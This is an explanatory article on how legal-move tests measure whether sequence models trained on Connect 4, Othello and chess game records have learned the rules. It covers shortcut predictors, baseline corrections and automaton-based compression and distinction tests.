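# High legal-move scores without the rules: Connect 4 and similar shortcut failures

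## What does a legal-move test measure, and what would it take to have the rules?

A legal-move test measures how often a neural network's predicted next move in a game is legal. The experimenter gives the network the first moves of a game and checks whether the rules allow the move the network rates most likely to come next. The network's legal-move score is the percentage of test positions in which that move is legal.

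The networks are sequence models, which take in a series of symbols and return a probability for every symbol that could come next. Large language models do this with text. The networks in most legal-move experiments are far smaller and are trained only on game records, which list the moves in the order they were played, with no rulebook or picture of the board. They are trained by next-token prediction. A token is one symbol in the model's vocabulary, in the simplest case one move. At each point in each recorded game, the training procedure compares the network's probabilities with the move the player made and adjusts the network to make that move slightly more probable. The procedure doesn't check whether moves are legal, so anything the network learns about the rules has to come from the records, which contain only legal moves.

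Researchers have taken high legal-move scores as a sign that a network has learned a world model, an implicit representation of a game's positions and how moves change them. Whether a score supports that conclusion depends on the game, the test positions and what "having the rules" means.

### The games and the first tests

In Connect 4, two players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid seven columns wide and six rows high. Each disc falls to the lowest free cell in its column. The first player to line up four discs in a row, column or diagonal wins, and a full board without such a line is a draw. Until the game ends, the only illegal move is to play in a full column, so even a predictor that ignores the board will usually pick a legal move.

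Othello is more demanding. It starts with two black and two white discs in the centre of an 8×8 board. A player may place a disc of their own colour only on an empty square where it and another disc of that colour trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between them. All the trapped discs then change colour. A player without a legal move passes, and the game ends when neither side can move. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs that may be several squares away. Those colours keep changing, and the game record lists only the squares where the players placed their discs.

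Games suit this research because a short program can list every legal move in a chess position, whereas no one can list every acceptable next word of an English sentence. An experimenter can therefore mark a predicted move as legal or illegal even when it differs from the one the player made. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) made this case for chess in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. They trained a 12-layer network on 200,000 games in a notation that gives only the starting and ending square of each move, so "f1b5" moves whatever piece is on f1 to b5. They then tested the network by giving it a game 51 to 100 moves long and the starting square of the next move, and having it predict the ending square. Its top choice was legal in 97.7% of 1,000 cases.

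They also used a stricter measure. If a piece had five legal ending squares, for example, they counted how many of the network's five most probable squares were legal. By this measure the score fell to 85.6%. When they named a piece other than the one the player had actually moved, the network's top choice was legal 91.9% of the time. The same network thus had three different scores, depending on how many of its choices they checked and whether they named the piece that was actually moved.

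*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to Othello. The network had a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc, and its top choice counted as an error if the move was illegal. The error rate was 0.01% for a network trained on games with moves chosen at random from the legal ones, and 5.17% for one trained on championship games. An untrained network had an error rate of 93.29%, so chance alone rarely produces a legal move in Othello, and a high score there is more informative than the same score in Connect 4. The gap between the two trained networks is harder to interpret because they differed in both the kind of play and the amount of data, with 20 million training games in the random set and roughly 112,000 in the championship set.

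The measure is still in use. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) report it for their chess networks, though they do not treat a high value as a guarantee.

### Positions and automata

A position, or state, is everything about the game so far that affects which continuations are legal. This can include facts the board doesn't show. In chess, a player whose king has moved and returned to its original square can no longer castle, even though the king is back where it started. A position also doesn't always include the full move history, since the order in which discs were played in Connect 4 often doesn't affect which continuations are legal. A transition is the change from one position to another caused by a move.

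Computer scientists write such rules as a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of positions, a starting position, and a table that gives the single next position for each position and move. An illegal move leads to a reject state, and every later move stays there.

A miniature Connect 4 shows the idea. It has two columns, left and right, each with room for two discs, and the players fill the board without regard to lines. Only the number of discs in each column affects which moves are legal, so 1–0 means one disc on the left and none on the right. From 0–0, a disc on the left leads to 1–0. From 2–0, a disc on the right leads to 2–1, and a disc on the left leads to the reject state. Left-then-right and right-then-left both lead to 1–1, so the same continuations are legal after either. The game has 19 legal sequences, counting the empty one, but only nine positions. Ordinary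 Connect 4, where the colours matter too, has about 4.5 trillion positions, and estimates for Othello go up to 10^28. A table of every position and move in either game would be too large to write out, but it would be finite, and the rules would determine every entry.

### Sound, complete and exact

Balogh and Jelasity call a model sound if it picks a legal move after every legal sequence that leaves at least one legal move. Soundness depends on both the model and the method for picking moves from its probabilities, which in most experiments is to take the most probable move. A perfect legal-move score doesn't establish soundness, because the score covers only a sample of sequences, while soundness covers all legal sequences, including games that no sensible player would play.

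A model is complete if it allows every legal move. A model can easily be sound or complete without being both. A Connect 4 program that always plays the leftmost column with room is sound, but it is far from complete because it allows only one move in each position. A blind guesser, which gives every column the same probability regardless of earlier moves, is complete but not sound, since it will eventually pick a full column.

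Incompleteness doesn't necessarily mean that a rule is missing. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute the drop from 97.7% to about 85% to training on real games. Strong players avoid many legal moves, so a network that imitates them may give a legal blunder about as little probability as an illegal move. Learning theory also suggests that soundness is a more realistic goal than completeness. Balogh and Jelasity cite E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem that no learner can use valid examples alone to identify every language that a finite automaton describes. They also cite a 2024 result by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan that a learner can, under reasonable assumptions, come to produce only valid sequences. Gold's theorem probably matters less for a board game, because a learner could in principle list its finitely many legal games, though in practice no training set comes close to including them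 all.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, ask for both properties at once. In their terms a model recovers the automaton if, after every legal sequence, the continuations of any length that it can generate are exactly the legal ones. "Can generate" here means with a probability above zero. They then define exact next-token prediction, which looks only one move ahead. Write m(a | s) for the probability that the model gives to move a after sequence s. Prediction is exact if, for every legal sequence s and every move a,

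m(a | s) > 0 if and only if a is legal after s.

Their proposition is that a model recovers the automaton if and only if its next-token prediction is exact. If the continuations match at every length, they match at length one, so next-token prediction is exact. For the converse, a continuation of, say, ten moves is legal exactly when each move is legal at its turn, and the model can generate it exactly when each move has positive probability at its turn. Exact next-token prediction makes these conditions the same at every step, so the model can generate the continuation if and only if the rules permit it.

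The proposition that single moves are enough to show whether a model has the rules holds for exact prediction after every sequence. The legal-move test doesn't establish that the model's predictions are exact or that they hold after every sequence, so the proposition doesn't justify relying on the test alone.

The first requirement, exactness, concerns all the moves the model allows and all those it excludes, while the score concerns only its top-ranked move. Networks of this kind give every token some probability, so on a literal reading none of them would ever exclude a move. Vafa and colleagues therefore count a move as excluded if its probability is below a cutoff, which is 1% in their main experiments. Balogh and Jelasity object that any such threshold is ad hoc, which is one reason they test soundness and look only at the move the model picks. The larger difficulty is that a model can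 be nearly exact without coming close to recovering the rules. If a rule forbids the move a network would otherwise pick in only one position out of a thousand, a network that has learned nothing of that rule can still score 99.9%, because the rule affects its score only in the other 0.1% of positions.

A legal-move test can't check every Othello position. The validation set of Li and colleagues held 3,796,010 random games of at most 60 moves, or fewer than 230 million test positions, while an Othello game can unfold in an estimated 10^58 or so ways. The sample is large enough to pin down an average over random games, but that average doesn't show where the exceptions lie. A model can be nearly perfect on the games that people or random generators tend to produce and still fail throughout a set of positions that those games rarely reach.

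### Rule, position and representation

A model may make an illegal move because it lacks the rule, for example that a bishop moves only along diagonals. Or it may have the rule but have lost track of the position, so that it applies bishop rules to a rook. The illegal move alone does not show which problem the model has, and the two problems have different remedies.

Toshniwal and colleagues sorted their network's illegal moves by type of error. If a white bishop is on f1 and a white pawn is diagonally next to it on g2, a network that moves the bishop sideways to g1 has probably misidentified the piece on f1. A network that moves it to g2 has probably failed to register the pawn. When the training set grew from 15,000 to 200,000 games, moves that were wrong for the type of piece fell from 168 per 1,000 test cases to 1. Moves through or onto a blocking piece fell only from 48 to 10, and moves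 that left the player's own king in check fell from 40 to 12. Adding the name of the piece to some of the moves in the smaller training set cut piece-type errors from 168 to 20. It hardly changed the other two kinds of error, which depend on several pieces at once, leaving 58 blocked moves and 38 that left the king in check.

The paper acknowledges that this sorting has limits. A network may move a bishop through a pawn because it has lost track of the pawn or because it never learned that the bishop's path must be clear, and the illegal move looks the same in both cases.

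Whether the network internally represents the board or the rules is another question. Vafa and colleagues define recovery by outputs alone, so a huge lookup table with no representation of the board would satisfy their definition. Conversely, Balogh and Jelasity found chess networks that picked illegal moves even though a probe, a small classifier trained to read the position from a network's internal activations, decoded a board on which those moves were illegal.

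### Shortcuts

A model can also lack the rule and still pick legal moves by relying on some other pattern in the data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this a shortcut, a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. Of the decision rules that fit the training data, some, including shortcuts, also give right answers on new data of the same kind. A smaller subset of these, which includes the rule the designers intended, still works when the data differ systematically from the training set.

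Their toy example is a small network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned location rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller. More pictures with the same arrangement, however many, could not have distinguished between sorting by location, shape or pixel count.

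The usual legal-move test has the same weakness. Experimenters typically train on part of a collection of games and test on the rest, so the test games are new but similar to the training games. This weakness is easier to fix with games than with pictures. Geirhos and colleagues note that for complex problems the intended solution is mostly impossible to formalise, but in Connect 4 or Othello it is the rulebook. An experimenter can therefore build any legal position, however strange, and still know which moves are legal.

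Li and colleagues went one step in that direction. Othello has four possible first moves, and they trained a network on 20 million random games after removing every game that began with one of the four, a quarter of all the ways to play. The error rate was still 0.02% on sequences that were not in the training data. This rules out the idea that the network had memorised whole games. It is weaker evidence against shortcuts, partly because, as they point out, different move orders can lead to the same board, so some of the test positions may have appeared in training. A local check such as "the square is empty and has an occupied neighbour" would also work as well after the missing opening as after the other three. That check alone would never reach 99.98% accuracy, since many empty squares next to a disc are illegal moves, but a large enough collection of such checks might.

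## How can a predictor that ignores the board pass in Connect 4?

A column in Connect 4 stays open until it is full, so on a tall enough board a predictor can come close to the Othello network's 99.98% without any local checks. Vafa and colleagues use a simplified version of the game to show how little a predictor may need to get a high legal-move score.

### The blind guesser

Their game, cumulative Connect-4, has seven columns and n rows. Play continues after four in a row and ends only when the board is full, after 7n moves. The record of a game is a string of 7n digits from 1 to 7, each giving the column of one move. As in the two-column miniature, a position is the number of discs in each column. Each column can hold from 0 to n discs, so there are (n + 1)^7 positions, or 823,543 with six rows and about 10^21 with 1,000.

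The predictor ignores the board and gives each column a probability of 1/7 after every sequence of moves. Vafa and colleagues point out that on a board with 1,000 rows, it still predicts a legal move in more than 99% of all positions. It can only predict an illegal move when a column is full, and that is true of few possible positions.

Press coverage presented this illustration as an experimental finding. According to MIT's news article on the research, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), a transformer (the type of neural network behind most large language models) can predict legal moves in Connect 4 nearly every time "without understanding any of the rules". Neuroscience News' *Can Language Models Really Understand?* repeated the sentence, and Travel Tomorrow reported that the transformers could predict moves in games like Connect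 4 and Othello.

The Connect 4 predictor is a formula that Vafa and colleagues wrote down to make a point about the test. Their numerical example uses a board with 1,000 rows, whereas a real one has six. They didn't train or test a transformer on Connect 4. They tested networks on taxi routes and Othello, and large language models on seating puzzles. The MIT article lists only New York navigation and Othello as the problems the researchers chose.

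The formula proves that a predictor can score above 99% without the rules. It provides no evidence that a trained network gets its score this way, or that a network trained on Connect 4 records would fail to learn when a column is full. A guess that ignores the board is also much less reliable on a board with only six rows.

### How often is a blind guess legal?

The answer depends on which positions the experimenter tests as well as on the height of the board. Suppose first that every combination of column heights is equally likely. A column then has n + 1 equally likely heights, from 0 to n, and it is full at only one of them. Whichever column the guesser names, the move is legal with probability

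n/(n + 1),

which is 85.7% for six rows and 99.9% for 1,000.

A stricter count includes only the positions in which all seven columns are open. In those positions the guesser's prediction is exact, because it allows every column and every column is legal. The seven heights are independent, so the share of such positions is

(n/(n + 1))^7,

or 34.0% for six rows and 99.3% for 1,000. The claim of "more than 99%" is therefore correct on both counts. On the first count a board needs 99 rows to reach 99%, and on the stricter one it needs about 700.

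Experimenters usually draw their test positions from game records, though, and some positions occur in games more often than others. One way to account for this is to treat every possible full-length game as equally likely. The n discs in any one column divide the other 6n moves of the game into n + 1 stretches: one before the first disc, one between each disc and the next, and one after the last. By symmetry, each stretch contains 6n/(n + 1) moves on average. The column is full during the final stretch.

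The guesser names that column on one-seventh of those moves. Since the same holds for all seven columns, it makes an average of 6n/(n + 1) illegal guesses per game. Dividing by the 7n moves in the game gives a legal share of

1 − 6/(7(n + 1)),

which is 87.8% for six rows and 99.91% for 1,000. The number of illegal guesses per game hardly changes with the height of the board. It is 5.1 on six rows and 6.0 on 1,000. The score rises because the taller board stretches the game from 42 moves to 7,000, so the same handful of errors makes up a smaller share.

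The random games that researchers use for training and testing follow a different pattern again. In these, each player picks at random among the columns that still have room, and some columns fill well before others. On a six-row board, when the first of any two columns fills up, the other has on average 2.7 spaces left. Each of those spaces stands for a later move that a player makes while the first column is full. There are 21 pairs of columns, so over a whole game there are about 57 combinations of a full column and a later move. The guesser names the full column in one-seventh of them, which makes 8.1 illegal guesses in 42 moves and a score of 80.7%. The general formula is

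1 − (6/7) × C(2n, n)/4^n,

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. For 1,000 rows it gives 98.5%, slightly below the 99% that the guesser reaches when all positions count equally.

| What the average covers | 6 rows | 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| All positions equally likely: the guess is legal | 85.7% | 99.90% |
| All positions equally likely: all seven columns are open | 34.0% | 99.3% |
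| All full-length games equally likely: the guess is legal | 87.8% | 99.91% |
| Players choose at random among open columns: the guess is legal | 80.7% | 98.5% |

The guesser has no single most probable move because all seven columns tie. But the columns are interchangeable in all the averages, so breaking the tie at random gives the same expected score as always predicting column 4.

A blind guess is more likely to be legal early in the game. On an ordinary six-row board, no column can be full until six moves have been played. In a random game that ignores wins, a blind guess is legal about 99% of the time over the first 21 positions, but only about 62% of the time over the remaining 21. A predictor can therefore score 99% without the rules if the test positions come from the first half of the game. In real games, a line of four can end play early, which removes some of the late positions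 where a blind guess is most likely to fail.

The form of the answer also matters. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained image-generating networks on pictures of standard Connect 4 boards. The network draws a disc in the cell where it will land rather than naming a column, so the move counts as legal only if the row is right too. The researchers never told it that discs fall. Each column has at most one landing cell, so at most 7 of the 42 cells are legal, and a disc drawn in a random cell would be legal at most 16.7% of the time. The network that draws single images got the cell right in all but one of 2,000 test positions, and the one that generates video got it right in all but eight.

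A predictor that ignores the board could not have produced those results. But we can learn little from them about networks trained on game records, because the networks that produced them see the board and don't have to work out the position from a list of moves. In a picture, the local check "an empty cell with a disc or the floor directly beneath it" is also the complete rule for where a disc can go, so the test can't distinguish the heuristic from the rule.

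### Always legal without knowing the height of the board

The blind guesser eventually makes illegal moves, but another simple predictor never does. It counts how often each column appears in the record so far and plays the least frequent one, choosing the leftmost if there is a tie.

Choosing the least-used column is legal after any legal sequence of moves that leaves space on the board. If some column isn't full, the least-used column can't be full either, because it has no more discs than that one. The predictor is therefore sound but not complete, because it allows only one column in each position. On a six-row board with five discs in each of six columns and four in the seventh, all seven columns are open, but the predictor allows only the seventh.

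The leftmost-open-column program from the previous section was also sound without being complete, but it has to check whether a column is full. The least-used-column predictor never uses n, so it makes the same choice after the same moves whether the board has six rows or 1,000. The only rule in cumulative Connect-4 is that a column holds at most n discs, yet a predictor with no information about that limit can still get a perfect legal-move score on every test set. Unlike the blind guesser, it does keep track of the position, since it needs the counts to compare the columns, but it lacks the rule that turns those counts into a list of legal moves.

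A top-choice test checks only whether the model's highest-ranked move is legal. Most positions have several legal moves, so a model can pick one without knowing exactly which moves are legal.

Checking more of the model's choices doesn't necessarily expose this shortcut. Toshniwal and colleagues used a stricter measure for chess, which checks as many top choices as there are legal moves. Suppose the predictor ranks all seven columns from least used to most used. Every open column has fewer than n discs and every full one has exactly n, so the open columns always come first. If five columns are open, they are the top five choices, and the predictor scores 100% on this measure too. It can do this because the experimenter supplies the number of legal moves. Without that number, the predictor would need the height of the board to separate the open columns from the full ones.

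A model that generates a whole game by itself needs even less information. It can start in column 1 and always move one column to the right, returning to column 1 after column 7. This fills a cumulative board of any height without an illegal move, and the model only has to remember the last move. The strategy would fail if someone else's moves had already filled the next column, but a test that uses only games the model generates from the start would never reveal this.

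Trained networks can also learn to find one legal move before they learn the others. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) follows a chess network through training. The network first learned to produce a single legal move, on boards like those in its training data and then on unfamiliar ones. It began to give higher probabilities to all the legal moves only after that. By the end of training it was almost perfect on both measures, but a researcher who tested only the top move partway through would have missed that the network had not yet learned the other legal moves.

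Training on strong play can make such a gap persist because, as Balogh and Jelasity note, next-token prediction on such games doesn't distinguish illegal moves from bad ones.

### Correcting a score for the baseline

The baseline is the score of a simple predictor on the same test. It can be very high in Connect 4 but is low in Othello. At the start of an Othello game, only four of the 60 squares where a player can put a disc are legal, so a uniform random guess is legal 6.7% of the time. The untrained network that Li and colleagues tested did about as well over whole games. Random guessing would probably do somewhat better later in the game, since an Othello position has about ten legal moves on average, but most guesses would still be illegal.

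A simple formula puts scores from such different games on one scale:

corrected score = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline).

The result is the share of the baseline's errors that the model avoids, so it is 0 for a model that only matches the baseline and 1 for a model that makes no errors. A score of 99% gives 0 if the baseline is also 99%, and about 0.99 if the baseline is 7%. Raising the Othello baseline to one in six, to allow for the larger number of legal moves in the middle of the game, still gives 0.99 after rounding.

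*Agent2World* (2025) applies this kind of correction to symbolic world models, which are explicit descriptions of an environment that a planning program can use to choose its actions. The score is the planner's reward with the model minus the reward from random actions, divided by the same difference when the planner uses the true environment.

The correction can change how two results compare. Toshniwal and colleagues tested one of their chess networks on two tasks. In the first, the network received a type of piece, such as a bishop, and had to name the square of the piece that the player moved next. In the second, it received the starting square and had to name the destination square. The network matched the player in 91.8% of cases on the first task and 54.7% on the second.

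These figures measure agreement with the player rather than legality, but the arithmetic is the same. A player often has only one or two pieces of a given type that can move, so choosing at random among the legal answers matches the player 86.0% of the time on the first task, but only 19.6% on the second. The corrected scores are 0.41 and 0.44, so by this measure the network did slightly better on the second task, where its raw score was far lower. A similar network trained on fewer games scored 78.8% on the first task. Its corrected score is −0.51, which means it did worse than a random choice among the legal squares.

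The baseline must be measured on the same positions as the score. A network that scores 99% on the first 21 positions of random six-row games has a corrected score of about 0, because a predictor that ignores the board also scores about 99% there. Over complete random games, the baseline is 80.7%, so a score of 99% gives a corrected score of 0.95.

A high baseline also makes the corrected score much noisier. Suppose a model scores 99.3% on 1,000 positions where the baseline is 99%. It makes seven errors where a blind guesser would make ten on average, so its corrected score is 0.3. The standard error of the raw score is about 0.0026, but the correction divides by 1 − 0.99, which raises the standard error to about 0.26, almost as large as the corrected score. Showing that the model does better than a blind guesser would take many more positions, or positions with more full columns.

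A more serious limitation is that the correction removes credit only for the baseline the experimenter chose, so any better shortcut still counts as an improvement. The least-used-column predictor scores 100%, which gives it a corrected score of 1 against any baseline below 100%, the same as a model that has the rule.

A published Go result shows how this could happen. Razlighi and colleagues also trained networks to place stones on a 19×19 Go board, and the one that draws single images chose a legal point 99.8% of the time. Almost every empty point in Go is legal, and the exceptions are mainly moves that would leave the player's own stones without a free adjacent point and moves that would repeat an earlier position. A predictor that only knows to avoid occupied points would therefore also be right nearly every time. On a board with 100 stones, a blind guesser that picks any of the 361 points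 is right about 72% of the time, which gives the network a corrected score of 0.99. Razlighi and colleagues take the 99.8% as evidence that the network inferred the rules of play, but the corrected score only rules out blind guessing. It leaves open whether the network knows the rules about capture and repetition.

An experimenter can use a better shortcut as the baseline, as Razlighi and colleagues did when they measured how well their networks played Connect 4. On a measure of how often a move keeps a winning position, the single-image network scored 67.5% and a simple one-move heuristic scored 60.4%. Corrected for this baseline, the network's score is 0.18, which is much less impressive than the raw figure. This method works only for shortcuts that the experimenter has thought of and that make some errors on the test. When a shortcut already scores 100%, as the least-used-column predictor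 does, the experimenter has to test something else, such as which longer series of moves the model allows.

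## How can a test separate positions that allow the same next moves?

An experimenter can separate such positions by testing series of moves instead of single moves. In cumulative Connect-4 with six rows, all seven columns are open both at the start of the game and after one disc in column 1. Any series of up to five moves is legal from either position. Of the 7^6, or 117,649, possible series of six moves, only one separates the two positions. It puts all six discs in column 1, which is legal from the empty board but not from the other position. With 1,000 rows, the shortest series that separates them is 1,000 moves long.

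A distinguishing continuation is a series of moves that is legal from one position and illegal from another. Vafa and colleagues based two tests on such continuations.

### The Myhill–Nerode theorem

The tests are based on a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s. Two move sequences are equivalent if every continuation is either legal after both or illegal after both. Myhill and Nerode showed that a finite automaton can describe a set of rules if and only if the sequences fall into a finite number of equivalence classes. The smallest such automaton, called the minimal automaton, has exactly one position for each class.

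Any two different positions of a minimal automaton therefore have a distinguishing continuation. If they had none, the sequences leading to them would be equivalent, and the minimal automaton would have one position instead of two.

The theorem does not limit the length of the continuation. Suppose a column holds different numbers of discs on two cumulative boards with n rows, and h discs on the board where it is fuller. Adding n − h + 1 discs to that column is one too many for that board, but they still fit on the other. The continuation therefore has to be longer when the columns are emptier, so boards with few discs in each column are the hardest to tell apart. A blind guess is also always legal on these boards.

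### The interior and the boundary

For two positions q₁ and q₂, Vafa and colleagues define the Myhill–Nerode interior as the set of continuations that are legal from both. The Myhill–Nerode boundary is the set of continuations that are legal from q₁ but become illegal from q₂ only at the last move. This excludes continuations that only add moves to a shorter one that already separates the positions.

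The miniature game with two columns and two rows is small enough to list both sets. Call the columns A and B, and let q₁ be the empty board and q₂ the board with one disc in A. q₂ has room for one more disc in A and two in B.

- The interior has eight sequences: A, B, AB, BA, BB, ABB, BAB and BBA.
- The boundary has six: AA, BAA, ABA, BBAA, BABA and ABBA.

Every sequence in the boundary ends with its second A, which fits on the empty board but not on the other.

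The order of the pair matters. Any continuation that is legal with a disc already in A is also legal on the empty board, so swapping q₁ and q₂ makes the boundary empty. This can't happen with two different cumulative boards that hold the same number of discs, because each has a column with fewer discs than the same column on the other.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the idea with two larger boards that have seven columns and the same legal next moves. The shortest sequence in the boundary has four moves and the longest has 30. They also give the number of 29-move sequences in the interior as about 8.8 × 10^27. That can't be right, because seven columns allow only 7^29, or about 3.2 × 10^24, sequences of that length, legal or not.

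The argument doesn't depend on the exact number. A model that treated the empty six-row board and the board with one disc as the same position would be right about 117,648 of the 117,649 six-move sequences. The mistake would barely change an average over all of them, so the tests score models only on the boundary.

### From boundaries to scores

Let s₁ and s₂ be move sequences that lead to q₁ and q₂. The model has a boundary of its own, which consists of the shortest continuations that it allows after s₁ but not after s₂. Write

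- B for the true boundary and B_m for the model's boundary,
- D for all continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂, whether or not they are the shortest, and
- D_m for all continuations that the model allows after s₁ but not after s₂.

With vertical bars for the number of sequences in a set, the two scores are

boundary recall = |B ∩ D_m| / |B|

boundary precision = |B_m ∩ D| / |B_m|.

Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model treats as separating the two sequences. Precision is the share of the model's boundary that actually separates the positions.

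The distinction test uses pairs of different positions and reports both precision and recall. The compression test uses two different sequences that lead to the same position. The rules allow the same continuations after both, so B and D are empty. Recall would be zero divided by zero, so the test reports only precision. Vafa and colleagues set the precision to 1 if the model's boundary is empty, as it should be. Otherwise the precision is 0, because any continuation in the boundary is an error.

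The blind guesser shows why one test isn't enough. It allows every continuation after every sequence, so it treats all sequences alike. Its compression score is a perfect 1 because it never separates sequences that lead to the same position, but its distinction recall is 0 because it never distinguishes different positions. A network can also do well on distinction and badly on compression, as one of the taxi-route networks did.

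The table gives the scores of other simple predictors on the miniature game. Its compression column compares AB with BA, which both lead to one disc in each column of the board. Its distinction columns compare the empty board with the board after A.

| Predictor | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blind guesser | 1 | undefined (0/0) | 0 |
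| Least-used column | 1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| A and B in turn | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Correct disc counts, but assumes three rows | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The least-used-column predictor, which gets a perfect legal-move score on every test set, does poorly on this test. From the empty board it plays A, B, A, B. After A it plays B, A, B. Its boundary is the single move A, which it allows from the empty board but not after A. Since A is legal from both positions, its precision is 0. Of the six sequences in the true boundary, it allows only ABA from the empty board. It doesn't allow ABA after A, so its recall is 1/6.

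A predictor that alternates between A and B makes the same moves in this pair of positions. But it chooses each move based only on the previous one, so it plays A after AB and B after BA. The compression test catches this difference because both sequences lead to the same position.

The predictor in the last row tracks the discs perfectly but uses the wrong board height. It allows one disc too many in each column, so it misses the whole true boundary, and its own boundary consists entirely of illegal sequences. Its distinction recall is the same as the blind guesser's. A low distinction score therefore doesn't show whether a model has lost track of the position or has the wrong rule.

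### Estimating the scores for a network

No one can list all the continuations that a real network allows, so Vafa and colleagues estimate the scores from samples. A continuation counts as allowed if the network gives every move in it a probability above their 1% cutoff.

For the compression test in the taxi experiments, a move is either one of eight compass directions or a marker that ends the trip. A position is the current intersection together with the destination.

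1. The experimenters draw a position at random.
2. They draw a route length and take two random walks of that length backwards from the intersection. This gives two different routes, s₁ and s₂, to the same position. They use only routes whose own directions all pass the 1% cutoff.
3. The network continues s₁ to the end of the trip 30 times, choosing only among directions above the cutoff.
4. The experimenters give the network s₂ followed by each of these continuations. If the probability of any direction is now too low to pass, the pair scores 0. Otherwise it scores 1.
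5. They average the scores over pairs of routes for each position, and then over positions.

Sampling can miss errors but can't create them, so the sampled score is an upper bound on the true score. If 10% of the network's continuations of s₁ would fail after s₂, 30 samples have about a 4% chance of missing all of them. If only 1% would fail, that chance rises to 74%. In a check on one taxi network, the score was 0.14 with 10 samples and 0.10 with 30, a difference that could be noise.

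For the distinction test, the experimenters draw two different positions and a route to each, s₁ and s₂. To measure recall, they work out the true boundary from the map by trying all continuations of up to five directions. They then check which of the boundary's sequences the network allows after s₁ but not after s₂. They report that higher limits gave similar results.

To measure precision, they again have the network continue s₁ 30 times. They keep the continuations that the network rejects after s₂ and cut each one off at the first rejected direction. They then use the map to count how many of these shortened continuations are legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂. The final scores are averages over 1,000 pairs of positions.

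The length of the continuations greatly affects the score. A network trained on random routes scored perfectly on compression when the experimenters compared only the next direction, but 50% when they compared complete continuations.

Working backwards from a position is harder in Othello, so Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and picked boards that at least two of the games had passed through. Random games soon diverge, so most of these boards probably come from the opening. For distinction, they compared boards reached after the same number of moves and used the rules to sample 30 continuations instead of listing the true boundary. These continuations run to the end of the game, so the test also covers differences that appear later.

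They also adapted the tests to large language models, using puzzles about which of three people sits in which of three seats. They did not have the models' token probabilities, so they gave a model some statements about the seating, asked whether a further statement was possible, and used its answer in place of the 1% cutoff. Each query was expensive, so they tried only five further statements for each position and did not measure distinction precision.

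### What the scores depend on

Vafa and colleagues repeated the taxi tests with cutoffs from 10% down to one in a million. The network trained on random routes scored as follows.

| Cutoff | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

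At the lowest cutoff, the network counts as allowing almost everything, so its compression and recall scores come close to the blind guesser's 1 and 0. No cutoff in the table brings all three scores near 1. The experimenters also tried two other rules for deciding which moves the network allows. One counted its few most probable moves, and the other counted the smallest set of moves that covers most of the probability. No setting of either rule gave a near-perfect result. We can therefore be fairly confident that this network has not recovered the street map, but a compression score of 0.46 means little without its cutoff.

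A cutoff can also turn a small difference into an error. If a network gives a move a probability of 1.1% after s₁ and 0.9% after s₂, the pair fails, even though the network treats the two sequences almost identically.

The least-used-column predictor scored 0 on precision because it never plays A right after A, and the test treats this avoidance of a legal move as a false rule. The test also penalizes networks that imitate skilled players for the legal moves they avoid.

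Records of human play also complicate the test, because the moves that led to a position can help predict the next one. Two chess games may reach the same position, one through sound moves and the other through a blunder that the opponent failed to punish. The player who blundered is more likely to blunder again, so a network that uses this information will predict the records better. It will also give different probabilities after two sequences that lead to the same position, which can make it fail the compression test. A low score for a network trained on curated games may therefore partly reflect what it has learned about players, and not only gaps in its knowledge of the rules.

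Random games avoid the problem, because the chance of each next move depends only on the position. Balogh and Jelasity trained some of their chess networks to spread probability evenly over the legal moves instead of predicting the player's move. This training doesn't favor strategically better moves over other legal ones. But it supplies a list of legal moves at every step, which game records don't contain, so success would be weaker evidence of what a network can learn from records alone.

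Both tests require a known automaton, because the experimenter has to know which sequences lead to the same position and which continuations are legal from it. These are easy to compute for a board game, but some simple languages have no finite automaton. If brackets can be nested to any depth, for example, each number of open brackets needs a different number of closing ones, so there are infinitely many equivalence classes. Vafa and colleagues name the restriction to finite automata as their main limitation, though they suspect that the central ideas carry over to richer settings. The soundness test that Balogh and Jelasity use avoids both this restriction and the cutoff.

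### Later versions of the tests

Laufer and Kleinberg (2025), in *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, replace the verdict on each continuation with a measure of how much the model's behaviour differs. Jon Kleinberg is also one of the researchers behind the original tests. In the new definition, a model (ε, δ)-matches an automaton if it meets two conditions:

- after any two sequences that lead to the same position, its behaviour differs by at most ε, and
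- after sequences that lead to different positions, the probability it gives to the continuations that the automaton treats differently diverges by at least δ.

A good model has a small ε and a large δ. The blind guesser behaves the same way after every sequence, so its ε is a perfect 0, but its δ is also 0. A move whose probability changes from 1.1% to 0.9% now counts as a small difference instead of a complete failure. Someone still has to decide how small ε and how large δ must be for a model to count as following the rules.

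A tolerance such as ε can fail to show which positions a model recognises. Suppose a model gives a move a probability of 10% after one sequence, 14% after another and 18% after a third, and the tolerance is five percentage points. The 14% case matches both of the others, but they don't match each other, so the three sequences can't be sorted into positions. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) distinguishes such similarity relations from equivalence relations, which divide sequences into classes. Fixed probability bands would give such classes, but their sharp edges would bring back the cutoff problem.

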